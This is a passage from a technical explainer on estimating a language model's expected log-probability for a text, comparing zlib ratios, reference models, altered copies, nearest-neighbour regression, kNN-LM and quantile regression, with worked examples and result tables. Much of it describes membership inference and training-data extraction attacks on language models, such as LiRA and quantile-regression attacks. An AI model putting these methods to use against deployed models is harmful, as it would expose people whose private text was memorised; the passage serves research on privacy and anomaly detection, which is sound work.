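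The zlib ratio worked less well in some cases. It found only one memorised string that looked random, as identifiers do, while the comparison with the smallest GPT-2 found 13. In *Bag of Tricks for Training Data Extraction from Language Models* (2023), it only marginally improved the selection of the true continuation from several that a model had generated. Continuations of the same passage may differ too little in compressibility for the correction to matter.

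The formula also assumes that all texts have the same length, because its numerator is a mean per token but its denominator is the size of the whole compressed text. Doubling the length of an unrepetitive document roughly doubles its compressed size and leaves its mean surprisal about the same, so the ratio roughly halves and the document looks more memorised. This did not affect the original experiment, where every text had exactly 256 tokens. With texts of mixed lengths, one should first divide the compressed size by the number of tokens.

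Chang and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing the mean surprisal by the share of a text's tokens that are distinct. On code from GitHub, this raised the true-positive rate from 45.9% to 69.8% at a false-positive rate of 1%.

All of this evidence concerns text that is too probable. Compression is a doubtful standard for text that is too improbable, because zlib can't shorten gibberish much. A random suffix therefore has a large compressed size, and correcting for that size offsets much of its surprisal.

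### A second model

Zlib acts as a very crude second model, and a real language model makes a more knowledgeable one. *Automatic Calibration for Membership Inference Attack on Large Language Models* (2025) gives the usual form as a difference in loss. In terms of log-probability it is:

residual = log p(text) under the main model − log p(text) under the reference model

The result of this correction depends on what the two models have in common. *TRAP* splits a set of records at random and trains one model on each half. Subtracting the main model's loss on a text from the other model's loss cancels what both models learned and leaves what the main model learned only from its own records. Averaged over the main model's training texts, this difference equals the gap between its loss on new texts and its loss on training texts.

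Such a closely matched reference model is useless for detecting strange documents. If neither half contains anything like a new document, both models assign it about the same low probability, so the residual is near zero. Detecting such documents requires a reference model that assigns them higher probability than the main model does.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, get this from a model's own history. A company that wants a model for legal work usually takes a general model (the base) and trains it further on legal documents, which is called fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model should gain a lot on legal texts and little on anything else. The score is the ratio of the two probabilities, or the difference in log-probability, and a text on which the fine-tuned model has gained little is probably foreign.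 These are some of the results with Llama 2 7B:

| Normal texts | Foreign texts | AUROC, likelihood | AUROC, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts (20 Newsgroups) | Sentences from film reviews (SST-2) | 0.8% | 100% |
| Five kinds of request to an assistant (SNIPS) | Two other kinds of request | 91.2% | 99.3% |
| Requests in 150 categories (CLINC150) | Requests outside them | 82.1% | 91.7% |
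| Legitimate emails (Enron) | Spam | 72.1% | 99.1% |
| Legitimate text messages (SMS) | Spam | 96.0% | 86.6% |

The raw score's 0.8% is so low mostly because newsgroup posts are much longer than single sentences. A per-token mean would probably have fixed much of this. The gain on short requests is a fairer measure, and it is still substantial. On CLINC150, however, a method that used the category labels reached 98.2%.

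The subtraction fails on the text messages. Zhang and colleagues explain that spammers misspell words on purpose to get past filters, so the base model also assigns spam a low probability, and the subtraction cancels the signal that would have identified it. When they fine-tuned the reference model on spam, the AUROC rose to 100%, but that requires examples of the anomaly in advance.

The ratio can also fail on short texts. Zhang and colleagues tried to recognise everyday questions put to MetaMath, a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on mathematics. The ratio for the question alone had an AUROC of only 5.4% with school mathematics problems as the normal texts and yes-or-no questions as the foreign ones. Letting MetaMath answer and calculating the ratio for the answer given the question raised the AUROC to 71.6%. The answers often make a foreign question easier to recognise. For example, when asked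 whether there are nuclear power plants in the US, MetaMath multiplied 60% by 50 states and concluded that there are 30.

A suitable reference model is not always available. Chang and colleagues note that training a comparable reference for a large pre-trained model is extremely expensive, and that an arbitrary existing model is a poor substitute because its training and architecture differ. Using many reference models, as Watson and colleagues did, is even more expensive.

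### Altered copies of the input

One can also change the text rather than the model. The extraction experiment did this in the simplest way, by scoring each text again in lowercase. This comparison was good at finding memorised headlines and error logs, which have unusual capitals.

Mattern, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison*, make about a hundred copies of a text, each with one word replaced, and average their scores:

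residual = log p(text) − average log p(altered copies)

Mattern and colleagues call the copies neighbours, but they make them by altering the input, not by retrieving them from a collection. A second model, BERT, generates the replacement words. If it only had to fill the gap in "The movie was …", it might produce "bad" where the original had "great". Mattern and colleagues therefore leave the original word in place and randomly drop 70% of its embedding, which makes BERT more likely to produce words of similar meaning.

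The tests used GPT-2 models fine-tuned on news summaries, tweets or Wikipedia articles. The table gives the share of training texts correctly identified as such at a false-positive rate of 1%. Random guessing would identify 1% of them.

| Standard of comparison | News | Tweets | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw loss) | 3.5% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| GPT-2 before fine-tuning | 4.2% | 5.7% | 1.2% |
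| Model trained on similar data (better of two) | 4.9% | 6.6% | not tested |
| Altered copies | 8.3% | 7.4% | 2.3% |
| Model trained on data from the same source | 18.9% | 13.9% | 11.7% |

Altered copies worked better than every reference model that an outsider could realistically train. They worked much worse than a reference model trained on the same source, and on Wikipedia they were not much better than guessing. The method is also slow because each text needs about a hundred extra runs of the model.

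Results on large pre-trained models are worse. Chang and colleagues cite a benchmark on which most membership tests, including this one, performed close to chance. Poor estimates of the expected log-probability are not necessarily the cause. Such models see most of their training data about once, so there may be little memorisation to detect.

The method assumes that a text and its altered copies would be equally probable if the model had never seen any of them. This is reasonable for detecting memorisation, where the exact wording matters. It is mostly the wrong comparison for detecting anomalies, because an altered copy of a strange text is usually strange too. For example, the dentist's invoice for forty pianos would still be strange with one word changed. The comparison could, however, expose a single wrong word, such as "herself" in "He went to the store herself", since some of the copies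 would correct it.

### Judging an input from the weights alone

The forum post *how 2 tell if ur input is out of distribution* proposes a test that needs only the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). Unlike the corrections above, it doesn't use the text's probability, and it needs no reference data. The test changes the input slightly and uses cosine similarity to measure how far the vectors inside the network move. If they move little, the input is supposed to be unfamiliar.

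The reasoning is that a network discards information its task doesn't require. It should therefore represent familiar inputs in fine detail and unfamiliar ones more alike, so that a small change affects the unfamiliar ones less. The author tried this on photographs, some with scribbles drawn over them, and reports that someone else had replicated the method in language models.

Such a test would be useful because people often have a model without its training data. The author complains that most published methods require a dataset, category labels or a particular type of classifier. A reader suggested training an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its inputs, and measuring how badly it reproduces a new input, but this also requires the training data.

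One reader objected that the difference between two of the pictures was unimpressive and that it is hard to judge from four images. The same reader asked why the method should work, since a network might respond quickly to some familiar inputs and slowly to others. The author answered with the argument about discarded information, which explains why a network might respond less to unfamiliar inputs on average, but not why it should respond alike to all familiar ones. If it doesn't, a small movement may only mean that the input is of a kind the network always treats coarsely, and one would need to know the expected movement for inputs of that kind.

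## How does nearest-neighbour regression predict the expected log-probability?

Nearest-neighbour regression estimates the expected log-probability of a text by averaging the log-probabilities that the same model gave to the most similar texts in a reference set. Unlike corrections based on word frequency or compressed size, it doesn't have to assume what makes a text hard to predict. If the model predicts patents badly, the patents in the reference set have low log-probabilities, so the estimate for a new patent is low too. But the method requires suitable reference texts and a distance measure that finds the right neighbours.

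### The procedure

Steps 1 to 3 prepare the reference set, and steps 4 to 6 score a new text.

1. Run the model over every reference text and store its mean log-probability per token. The model should not have trained on these texts, because memorised texts would make the expectation too high.
2. Compute features of each text, such as its length, the mean log frequency of its words, how deeply its clauses are nested, and an embedding.
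3. Scale the features so that none of them dominates the distance merely because of its units.
4. Compute the same features for the new text and retrieve the k reference texts closest to it.
5. Average the neighbours' log-probabilities, giving closer neighbours more weight, and calculate how widely they vary around the average.
6. Subtract the average from the new text's log-probability and divide by the spread.

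If y is the log-probability of the new text, and neighbour j has log-probability yⱼ and lies at distance dⱼ, the calculation is:

wⱼ = exp(−dⱼ² / σ²)

expected = sum of wⱼyⱼ / sum of wⱼ

spread² = sum of wⱼ(yⱼ − expected)² / sum of wⱼ

standardised residual = (y − expected) / spread

The weights and the weighted average come from *Contextual Spatial Outlier Detection with Metric Learning* (Zheng, Brantley and colleagues, 2017), which uses them to find water samples with more methane than their surroundings would explain, a possible sign of a leaking gas well. The paper sets σ to the standard deviation of the distances. A neighbour at distance σ counts for 37% as much as an exact match, and one at twice that distance counts for 2%. The paper also gives each neighbourhood a confidence score, because a deviation means less where the neighbours' values vary more. Dividing by the spread serves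 the same purpose here.

Differences in mean log word frequency seldom exceed a few nats, so without scaling, a difference of 200 tokens in length would outweigh them. The usual remedy is to divide each feature by its standard deviation. This is not enough for embeddings, because their 384 scaled numbers together contribute about 384 times as much to the squared distance as length does.

Instead of fixing the weights of the features by hand, one can learn them. Zheng and colleagues multiply the features by a matrix A before measuring distance and adjust A to reduce the error of the regression:

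d² = ‖A(x − x′)‖²

If A is the identity matrix, this is the ordinary squared Euclidean distance. On a set of house sales, ordinary distance mixed expensive and cheap houses, while the learned distance brought houses with similar prices closer together. Minimising the squared error would let a few anomalies in the reference set distort A, so the method minimises something close to the absolute error, which gives large errors less influence. Applied to text, it would bring together texts that are about equally hard for the model to predict.

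### A worked example

Suppose that a corpus has a mean log-probability of −3.0 and a spread of 0.6. A patent sentence scores −4.1 and a plain line of dialogue scores −3.6. Each has five neighbours, which for simplicity all have the same weight. (With so few neighbours, it's better to divide the sum of squares by k − 1 than by k, as the table does.)

| | Patent sentence | Line of dialogue |
|---|---|---|
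| Log-probability | −4.1 | −3.6 |
| Standardised against the whole corpus | −1.8 | −1.0 |
| Neighbours | −4.3, −3.9, −4.2, −4.0, −4.4 | −2.3, −2.5, −2.4, −2.2, −2.6 |
| Expected | −4.16 | −2.40 |
| Spread of the neighbours | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Residual | +0.06 | −1.20 |
| Standardised residual | +0.3 | −7.6 |

The patent looks more suspicious than the dialogue when each is compared with the whole corpus, but comparing each with its neighbours shows that the patent is ordinary and the dialogue is far more surprising than expected.

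The figure of −7.6 overstates the evidence, because five values give only a rough estimate of the spread. If log-probabilities of such dialogue are normally distributed, and we allow for errors in the estimated mean and spread, an ordinary line would score this low about once in a thousand times. If the mean were known to be exactly −2.40 and the spread exactly 0.16, it would happen less than once in ten trillion times.

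The result also depends on the neighbours being normal. If we replace the −2.6 among the dialogue neighbours with a garbled line at −5.0, the expectation drops to −2.88 and the spread rises to 1.19. The standardised residual is then only −0.6, so one bad neighbour is enough to make the anomaly look ordinary. The median of the five neighbours is still −2.4, which is a good reason to prefer medians when nobody has checked the reference set.

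### Choosing the number of neighbours

One can choose k by leave-one-out cross-validation. For each candidate k, this method predicts every reference text's log-probability from its k nearest neighbours among the other reference texts, then averages the squared errors. One then keeps the k with the lowest average error. This takes little compute because it reuses the stored log-probabilities instead of running the language model again.

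For example, suppose that the reference set consists of the ten neighbours in the table above, and that each text is closer to the four others of its own kind than to any text of the other kind.

| k | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.068 |
| 4 | 0.043 |
| 9 | 0.990 |

A single neighbour gives a noisy prediction. (The figure for k = 1 assumes that the nearest text predicts no better than any other text of the same kind.) Using four neighbours averages out some of the noise, but using nine brings in the texts of the other kind, and the error rises more than twentyfold.

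Real reference sets often contain near-duplicates, such as the same press release on several websites. Leave-one-out then favours a very small k, because many texts have a near-copy that predicts their value almost exactly, while a new text usually has none. Leaving out all texts from the same source together is safer, because a paragraph then can't be predicted from the next paragraph of its own document.

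The best k for estimating the average log-probability may be too small for estimating the spread. If the values are roughly normal, a spread estimated from five neighbours has a typical error of about 35%, compared with about 10% for 50 neighbours. One can use a few close neighbours for the average and a larger group for the spread.

### Does the baseline predict anything?

Before trusting the residuals, one should check that the neighbours predict log-probability better than the global mean does. This requires fresh texts that played no part in choosing k or the feature weights. The usual summary is:

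R² = 1 − (squared error of the neighbour prediction / squared error of the global mean)

In the small illustration, k = 9 means predicting each text from the mean of all the others, so the last row of the table is the error of the global mean. With four neighbours, R² is 1 − 0.043/0.990, or about 0.96, but real texts would not fall into such clear groups.

An R² of zero means the neighbours predict no better than the global mean. If the k neighbours are no better than a random sample, R² is negative, about −1/k, because the average of k random texts is a noisier estimate than the average of the whole corpus. With five such neighbours, the squared error would be 20% higher than the global mean's, and the residual would be a worse score than the raw log-probability.

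A high R² can also mislead. The ten texts give an R² of 0.96 only because the neighbours separate patents from dialogue. Within each kind, the neighbours predict no better than the average for that kind. If the reference texts have labels such as "patent", a useful further check is to compare the regression's predictions with the mean for each label. If the regression does no better, a table of those means could replace it.

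Predicting log-probability well doesn't guarantee that the residual will detect anomalies. A text's neighbours have similar features, so the residual can't show that those features are unusual. For example, if one feature is the share of misspelled words, a garbled document is compared with other garbled documents and its residual looks ordinary. Adding that feature would probably raise R² but make the detector worse.

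Nobody appears to have published this comparison for a language model, so we don't know how much of the variation in log-probability retrieved neighbours would explain. Hu and colleagues found correlations between paired sentences, but these are only indirect evidence that neighbours would explain some of it.

### Noise, distance and the amount of data

Two kinds of error affect the expectation. To see how they depend on k, suppose that the log-probability of a text with features x is f(x) plus random variation with variance s². The average of k neighbours (weighted equally) differs from f(x) for two reasons. The random variation of the neighbours doesn't cancel completely, which adds s²/k to the squared error. The neighbours also have somewhat different features, so their own expected values differ from f(x). If f changes by at most L per unit of distance, and the farthest neighbour lies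 at distance r, this bias is at most Lr. Together:

squared error ≤ L²r² + s²/k

A larger k reduces the noise but increases r. How quickly r grows depends on the number of dimensions, d. The volume of a ball of radius r is proportional to r to the power of d, so if n reference texts are spread fairly evenly, the number inside the ball is proportional to n × r^d. Setting that number to k gives:

r ∝ (k/n)^(1/d)

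The squared bias is therefore proportional to (k/n)^(2/d), while the noise is proportional to 1/k. The total is smallest when the two are of similar size, and equating them gives:

best k ∝ n^(2/(2+d))

squared error ∝ n^(−2/(2+d))

To halve the squared error, one has to multiply the size of the reference set by 2^((2+d)/2), which soon becomes impractical:

| Effective dimensions | Squared error falls as | Data needed to halve it |
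|---|---|---|
| 2 | n^(−1/2) | 4 times as much |
| 5 | n^(−2/7) | 11 times |
| 10 | n^(−1/6) | 64 times |
| 20 | n^(−1/11) | 2,048 times |

If we assume 20 effective dimensions, for example, someone with 10,000 reference texts would need about 20 million, and the best k would only double. Effective dimensions are the independent directions in which the texts vary. An embedding may contain 384 numbers, but they vary together, so it has far fewer effective dimensions.

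This calculation is pessimistic because it assumes only that f changes gradually. If log-probability depends mainly on length, word frequency and a few aspects of genre, a learned distance could ignore the other directions. Going from 20 dimensions to 5 would reduce the factor from 2,048 to 11.

The squared error here also measures only the error in the expectation. Individual texts still vary around the expectation, however accurate it is. If that variation has a variance of 0.09 and the squared error is 0.02, the residuals have a standard deviation of about 0.33. Halving the squared error lowers this only to about 0.32, which would hardly justify collecting 2,000 times as many texts.

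Bias does the most harm at the edges of the reference set. The longest and most technical patent on file has only shorter and simpler neighbours, so its expected log-probability is likely to be too high, which makes an ordinary text look anomalous. *Robust Contextual Outlier Detection* (Liang and Parthasarathy, 2016) gives the example of credit-card customers whose spending is in proportion to their very unusual incomes, but who have hardly anyone to be compared with. An earlier method ranked one of these customers as the most anomalous, and gave the lowest anomaly scores to three other customers whose spending was out of proportion to their incomes.

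Their solution is to combine the neighbours with a regression over the whole dataset:

expected = λ × neighbour average + (1 − λ) × global regression

λ = √(number of neighbours / largest number of neighbours that any item has)

Every text above a fixed similarity counts as a neighbour, so the number of neighbours varies. If there are none, the regression alone supplies the expectation. If a text has four neighbours and the text with the most has 100, then λ, the weight on the neighbour average, is 0.2. With a neighbour average of −2.4 and a regression estimate of −2.8, the expectation is −2.72. The regression is more biased than the neighbour average because it misses local patterns, but it is less noisy. The basic procedure instead always retrieves k texts, even if the closest one is nothing like the input, so anyone using it should at least report the distance to the neighbours alongside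 the residual.

### Contextual anomaly detection

Outside language modelling, researchers have long compared items with others in similar circumstances, which is called conditional or contextual anomaly detection. Song, Wu and colleagues (2007) motivate their method in *Conditional Anomaly Detection* by noting that people stop using software that reports too many unremarkable items. The method separates the variables that describe an item's circumstances from those that can make it anomalous. For example, a forest-fire detector should not raise the alarm because of an unusual latitude, but it needs the latitude to determine which temperatures are normal. For texts, the features describe the circumstances, and the log-probability is the variable that can be anomalous.

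*Dealing with Uncertainty in Contextual Anomaly Detection* (Bindini, Perini and colleagues, 2025) traces the same calculation to growth charts and other medical reference ranges from the 1970s onwards, a literature that computer scientists mostly didn't cite. To judge whether a patient's aorta is too wide, a doctor predicts its diameter from age, sex, height and weight, subtracts the prediction from the measurement and divides by the typical error. The result, which doctors call a Z-score, is a standardised residual that uses a regression instead of neighbours to make the prediction. Doctors often treat a value above 2 as abnormal.

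Unlike a widened aorta, which doesn't change the patient's height, an anomaly in a text can change the features as well as the log-probability, because both come from the same words. The nearest neighbours of the dentist's invoice for forty pianos might be invoices from piano dealers, and it would look normal among them.

*Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) addresses a similar problem in sensor data by retrieving past readings similar to the current one, measuring similarity only on the sensors that still look normal. In its example, comparison with randomly chosen readings wrongly implicated several healthy sensors, while comparison with the retrieved readings identified only the faulty one. An analogous method for text would judge a suspicious paragraph using features of the rest of the document.

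### Quantiles instead of a mean

A mean and a spread describe the neighbours poorly if their log-probabilities form two clusters. Suppose half the neighbours of a software document are boilerplate at about −0.4 and the other half are original prose at about −3.0. Their mean is −1.7, so the document has a residual of zero if it scores −1.7, although none of its neighbours has a log-probability close to that.

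*Explainable contextual anomaly detection using quantile regression forests* (Li and van Leeuwen, 2023) addresses this by estimating the whole distribution. The method retrieves the k nearest items by their contextual features and trains a quantile regression forest on them. This is a collection of decision trees that keep all the training values in their leaves, whereas an ordinary forest keeps only averages. The forest gives the percentiles of the expected value. Each interval between neighbouring percentiles contains 1% of the probability, so items are sparse in wide intervals. The anomaly score is the width of the interval that contains the observed value, and it increases for values beyond the outermost percentiles. The software document at −1.7 would fall into a very wide interval and get a high score.

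For language-model scores, this method has two disadvantages. Estimating percentiles takes many more than five neighbours, and the more distant ones add bias. The score also has no sign, so it doesn't distinguish a text that is too surprising from one that the model may have memorised. That requires a separate check of which side of the median the text is on.

### How neighbour methods compare with regression

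Bindini and colleagues compared several contextual methods on five small tables of measurements, each with 308 to 4,177 rows. They rescaled one variable to run from 0 to 1, then created anomalies by shifting it up or down by 0.1 to 0.5 in a few rows, leaving the context unchanged. Their own method, the normalcy score, uses Gaussian processes, a flexible kind of regression that also estimates how uncertain its predictions are. The isolation forest is a standard anomaly detector that treats all variables alike.

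| Method | Abalone | Concrete | Electric motors | Fish toxicity | Yachts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalcy score | 96% | 89% | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Z-score from a linear regression | 95% | 86% | 100% | 91% | 82% |
| Neighbours with quantile forest (Li and van Leeuwen) | 90% | 93% | 98% | 86% | 96% |
| Neighbours blended with regression (Liang and Parthasarathy) | 93% | 79% | 90% | 84% | 78% |
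| Isolation forest | 77% | 62% | 83% | 71% | 79% |

These figures are AUROCs. Accounting for context helped in nearly every case, but retrieving neighbours was not clearly the best way to do so. The linear regression beat the blended method on all five tables and the quantile forest on three. These tables have only a few contextual variables, whose effects may be simple enough for a linear regression to capture. A text's features could relate to its log-probability in a more complicated way, which would favour retrieving neighbours, but text also has many more dimensions, which would make neighbours less useful.

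A Z-score that uses a single spread for all items is too small in contexts where values vary little and too large where they vary a lot. To isolate this effect, Bindini and colleagues ran a version of their method with one spread throughout. The area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.88 to 0.57 on the yacht table and by between 0 and 0.08 on the other tables. Log-probabilities probably vary more in some kinds of text than in others, for example among patents, poems and chat messages, so a local spread seems a reasonable default for text if there are enough neighbours to estimate it.

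Their method also reports an interval around each score, which is wide where the data contain few similar items. Declining to judge the 5% of items with the widest intervals raised the AUROC from 89% to 92% on the concrete dataset and from 97% to 100% on the yacht dataset. With retrieved neighbours, one could similarly decline to judge texts whose neighbours are too few or too far away.

### Surprisal-based nearest neighbours

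*Surprisal Driven k-NN for Robust and Interpretable Nonparametric Learning* (Banerjee, Hazard and colleagues, 2023) also combines surprisal with nearest neighbours, but for tables of data. Its surprisal measures how unlikely an error is in predicting a quantity, such as a price or a temperature, and doesn't involve a language model.

They assume that absolute prediction errors follow an exponential distribution. If the average error is r, the probability of an error larger than v is exp(−v/r), so its surprisal is:

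−log(exp(−v/r)) = v/r

The surprisal of an error is therefore the error divided by its typical size. This is again a standardised residual, except that it ignores the sign and uses the mean absolute error instead of the standard deviation. In the worked example, the dialogue neighbours differ from their mean by 0.12 on average. The line of dialogue differs from its expected value by 1.20, so its surprisal is 10 nats. The patent's neighbours differ from their mean by 0.168 on average, and the patent differs from its expected value by 0.06, so its surprisal is about 0.4 nats.

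Banerjee and colleagues use the same idea to scale features. For each feature, they leave out one item at a time, predict its value from the other items and average the errors. They then divide differences in that feature by its average error, so that features that are harder to predict count for less. The errors and the distance depend on each other, so they repeat the calculation, and the values usually settle after three or four rounds. This scaling could replace the division by standard deviations in step 3, but it gives more weight to features that other features can predict, which may not be the ones that predict log-probability.

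Anomaly detection uses the inverse of this ratio, called conviction, which is the expected surprisal divided by the observed surprisal. Residual conviction compares an item's prediction error with those of its neighbours, so it would be about 0.1 for the dialogue. Similarity conviction compares an item's distance from its neighbours with their distances from their own neighbours. On 20 standard datasets, flagging every item with a similarity conviction below 0.7 gave an average F1 score (which weights precision and recall equally) of 0.49, compared with 0.45 for the best of the six rival methods and 0.38 for the isolation forest.

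These results concern similarity conviction, which detects items that lie unusually far from others. They don't show that residual conviction finds items with ordinary features and an unexpected outcome, which is what matters for log-probability. In text, similarity conviction would flag a Spanish recipe among court reports because the stored texts include nothing similar, but it would probably miss the odd line of dialogue because its neighbours are close.

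### kNN-LM changes the predictions instead

The name most likely to cause confusion is kNN-LM, a method that uses nearest neighbours to improve a language model's predictions. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, store a vector for the context before every token in a collection of text, together with the token that came next. When the model has to predict a token, the method retrieves the 1,024 stored contexts most similar to the current one and sees which tokens followed them. It then mixes the two sets of probabilities:

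p(token) = λ × p(token among the neighbours) + (1 − λ) × p(token under the model)

The neighbours' probabilities give more weight to closer contexts. Suppose the model gives a rare surname a probability of 0.02, but the surname follows most of the similar contexts, so the neighbours give it 0.60. With λ at 0.25, the value that worked best on Wikipedia text, the mixture gives it 0.165, which raises its log-probability from −3.9 to −1.8.

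Nearest-neighbour regression would leave the model's log-probability of −3.9 unchanged and estimate the expected value from the log-probabilities the model gave to similar texts. It stores one log-probability per text, whereas kNN-LM stores a vector and a token for every position. kNN-LM outputs another raw log-probability without estimating what is normal for similar texts, so a patent would still tend to score lower than a line of dialogue.

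Letting a model retrieve from the right texts can nevertheless remove part of the difference in log-probability between kinds of text. A model trained on Wikipedia had a perplexity of 34.84 on books, compared with 11.89 for a model trained on books. When Khandelwal and colleagues gave the Wikipedia model a store of book passages to retrieve from, its perplexity fell to 20.47, which closed about half of the gap in nats per token. Retrieval could also hide an anomaly, because a store that contains similar odd texts would make a new one more probable.

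On Wikipedia text, retrieval lowered their model's perplexity from 17.96 to 16.06 when the vectors came from one point in the final layer, but only to 17.07 when they came from the layer's output. Vectors from the scoring model may therefore be worth trying as features for the regression, though a vector that is good for predicting the next token may not be good for predicting how hard a whole text is. Results also kept improving as they retrieved more neighbours, up to 1,024, probably because distant ones got so little weight. A weighted average in the regression should similarly be less sensitive to the choice of k than a plain one.

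## Can a trained model predict the expectation better than retrieval?

Instead of retrieving similar texts, one can train a small model to predict a text's expected log-probability from the text itself. The evidence that this works comes from membership inference, where such models have matched methods that need much more compute. Nobody appears to have compared them with retrieved neighbours on the log-probabilities of text, so parts of the comparison below rely on reasoning rather than direct evidence.

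### Reference models

The expensive methods train many reference models on similar data, as Watson and colleagues did to find an item's average score. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, also estimate how much the score varies from one reference model to the next. In their likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), each item is in the training data of half the reference models. They fit one normal distribution to the item's scores under the models trained on it, another to its scores under the rest, and compare the two densities at the observed score:

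Λ = normal(score; μ_in, σ_in) / normal(score; μ_out, σ_out)

A large Λ means that the item was probably in the training data. A cheaper version uses only reference models that never saw the item and asks how often they would produce so high a score. This depends on a standardised residual:

z = (score − μ_out) / σ_out

Suppose a text has a log-probability of −2.1, and reference models that never saw it average −2.5. If their scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, z is 4, and a value at least that high would occur by chance about once in 30,000 times. If the standard deviation is 0.3, z is 1.3, which would be reached or exceeded about once in 11 times.

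On CIFAR-10 images, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the raw loss identified none of the training images and subtracting the mean identified 1.3%. Replacing log p with log(p/(1−p)), which is closer to normally distributed, raised this to 4.7%. Then dividing by each image's own spread did not improve the result, although the spreads helped considerably in the full version with both distributions. With fewer than 64 reference models, using one spread for all images worked better, because the separate estimates were too noisy. A spread estimated from a handful of retrieved neighbours may also be too noisy.

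Carlini and colleagues also tried subtracting a typical score for each class of image, such as each breed of dog. This didn't help at low false-positive rates. For text, a table of average log-probabilities by genre might be too coarse in the same way.

The main drawback is the amount of computation required. Carlini and colleagues trained 256 reference models for most datasets. One dataset was a collection of Wikipedia sentences, on which they trained small GPT-2 models for 20 passes. LiRA identified 1.4% of the training sentences at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 1.1% for Watson and colleagues' method and 0.1% for the raw loss.

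Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 models with up to a billion parameters to test how well LiRA works on ordinary pre-training. They used 128 reference models per attack because doubling that number improved the AUROC by only 0.2%. When the models saw each text once, the AUROC ranged from 54.7% to 69.9%. Training a small model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUROC from 62.0% to 74.4%. Membership tests that use less compute therefore fail on large models partly because they estimate the expectation poorly and partly because models memorise little from one pass over the data. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that LiRA's success is closely related to the ratio of a model's loss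 on new data to its loss on training data.

LiRA, like any method that uses closely matched reference models, would not find strange documents. It is useful here as a standard for judging less compute-intensive estimates of the expected score.

### Quantile regression

Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Membership Inference Attacks via Quantile Regression*, replaced the reference models with a single regressor, a model that predicts a number. They score items that were not in the training data, then train the regressor to predict from each item a threshold that only a small share α of such scores should exceed. An item that scores above its own threshold was probably in the training data.

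Training a regressor to minimise the squared error would teach it to predict the mean. To make it predict a quantile, Bertran and colleagues minimise the pinball loss. For a threshold q and an observed score s, the loss is:

α × (q − s) if the score is below the threshold

(1 − α) × (s − q) if the score is above it

When α is small, a score above the threshold costs much more than one equally far below it, which pushes the threshold up until few scores exceed it. Take the five dialogue neighbours from the earlier example, with log-probabilities of −2.6, −2.5, −2.4, −2.3 and −2.2, and set α to 20%. At a threshold of −2.25, only −2.2 lies above, by 0.05, which costs 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. The other four lie below by 0.35, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05, which together cost 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.16. The average loss is 0.20 / 5 = 0.04. Two other thresholds do worse:

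| Threshold | Average pinball loss | Share of scores above |
|---|---|---|
| −2.40 | 0.06 | 40% |
| −2.25 | 0.04 | 20% |
| −2.10 | 0.06 | 0% |

With α = 0.2, the best threshold leaves exactly 20% of the scores above it. Raising the threshold slightly increases the loss by α per unit for every score below it and reduces the loss by 1 − α per unit for every score above it. If u is the share of scores above the threshold, the two effects balance when α(1 − u) = (1 − α)u, which gives u = α. All these scores come from items outside the training data, so u is the false-positive rate.

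Bertran and colleagues prove that the same holds for a regressor with a different threshold for each item, if one can shift all its predictions by a constant. The guarantee covers only the average over all items, so with α at 1%, the regressor could falsely flag 2% of dialogue and no patents if the two are equally common. If one can also shift the predictions for patents separately, the best regressor has the right false-positive rate among patents too. Both results assume that the regressor minimises the expected loss, which a regressor trained on limited data does only approximately.

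To find anomalies, one would instead predict a low quantile and flag texts that score below it. The mathematics is the same, but the tests described here all look for scores that are too high.

Bertran and colleagues tested the method on images and tables of data, not on text. They reported precision, which we can convert to true-positive rates if we assume equal numbers of training and non-training items. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the regressor identified about 28% of the training images in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, while LiRA with eight reference models identified about 8%. On CIFAR-10, the regressor did much worse than LiRA, identifying about 0.2% compared with 1.5%. They suspect that the 25,000 images available for training the regressor were too few.

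In all their image experiments, the method whose thresholds had the lowest pinball loss on images outside the training data was also the best at membership inference. This suggests that comparing pinball loss on fresh normal texts is an easy way to choose between a regressor and retrieved neighbours. For anomaly detection, though, better prediction does not always help.

### Small regressors for large language models

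*Order of Magnitude Speedups for LLM Membership Inference* (Zhang, Bertran and Roth, 2024) contains the most relevant test. Its regressors predict the mean log-probability per token that a large language model gives to a document, which is the expected log-probability needed to compute a residual.

They used three datasets: short news items (AG News), Wikipedia text (WikiText) and full news articles (XSum). They fine-tuned models of up to 7 billion parameters on half of each dataset, and the main results are for models that saw each text once. From the other half, they used between 52,000 and 101,000 texts to train the regressors and kept the rest for testing. Each regressor started as a language model with 125 or 160 million parameters, which they trained further to output a mean μ and a spread σ for any text. The threshold follows from these:

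threshold = μ + c × σ

If scores are normally distributed, c is 2.33 for a false-positive rate of 1% and 3.09 for 0.1%. This assumption is hard to avoid at such low rates, because only about 50 of 50,000 training texts lie above a 0.1% threshold. If the real distribution has a heavier tail, the actual false-positive rate can differ from the intended one.

Zhang and colleagues averaged the outputs of five regressors. The combined variance is the average of their variances plus the variance of their means, so it grows when the regressors disagree. For example, if two regressors predict −2.4 and −2.8, each with a standard deviation of 0.2, the combined prediction is −2.6 with a standard deviation of about 0.28.

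The table shows the share of training texts identified at a false-positive rate of 0.1% for Pythia-6.9b, a model with 6.9 billion parameters. The reference models are versions of Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters.

| Standard of comparison | AG News | WikiText | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw loss) | 0.3% | 0.04% | 0.2% |
| Compressed size (zlib) | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Four reference models, separate spreads | 2.0% | 10.5% | 7.8% |
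| Four reference models, one spread for all texts | 4.0% | 5.9% | 22.5% |
| Five regressors | 7.0% | 19.3% | 36.9% |

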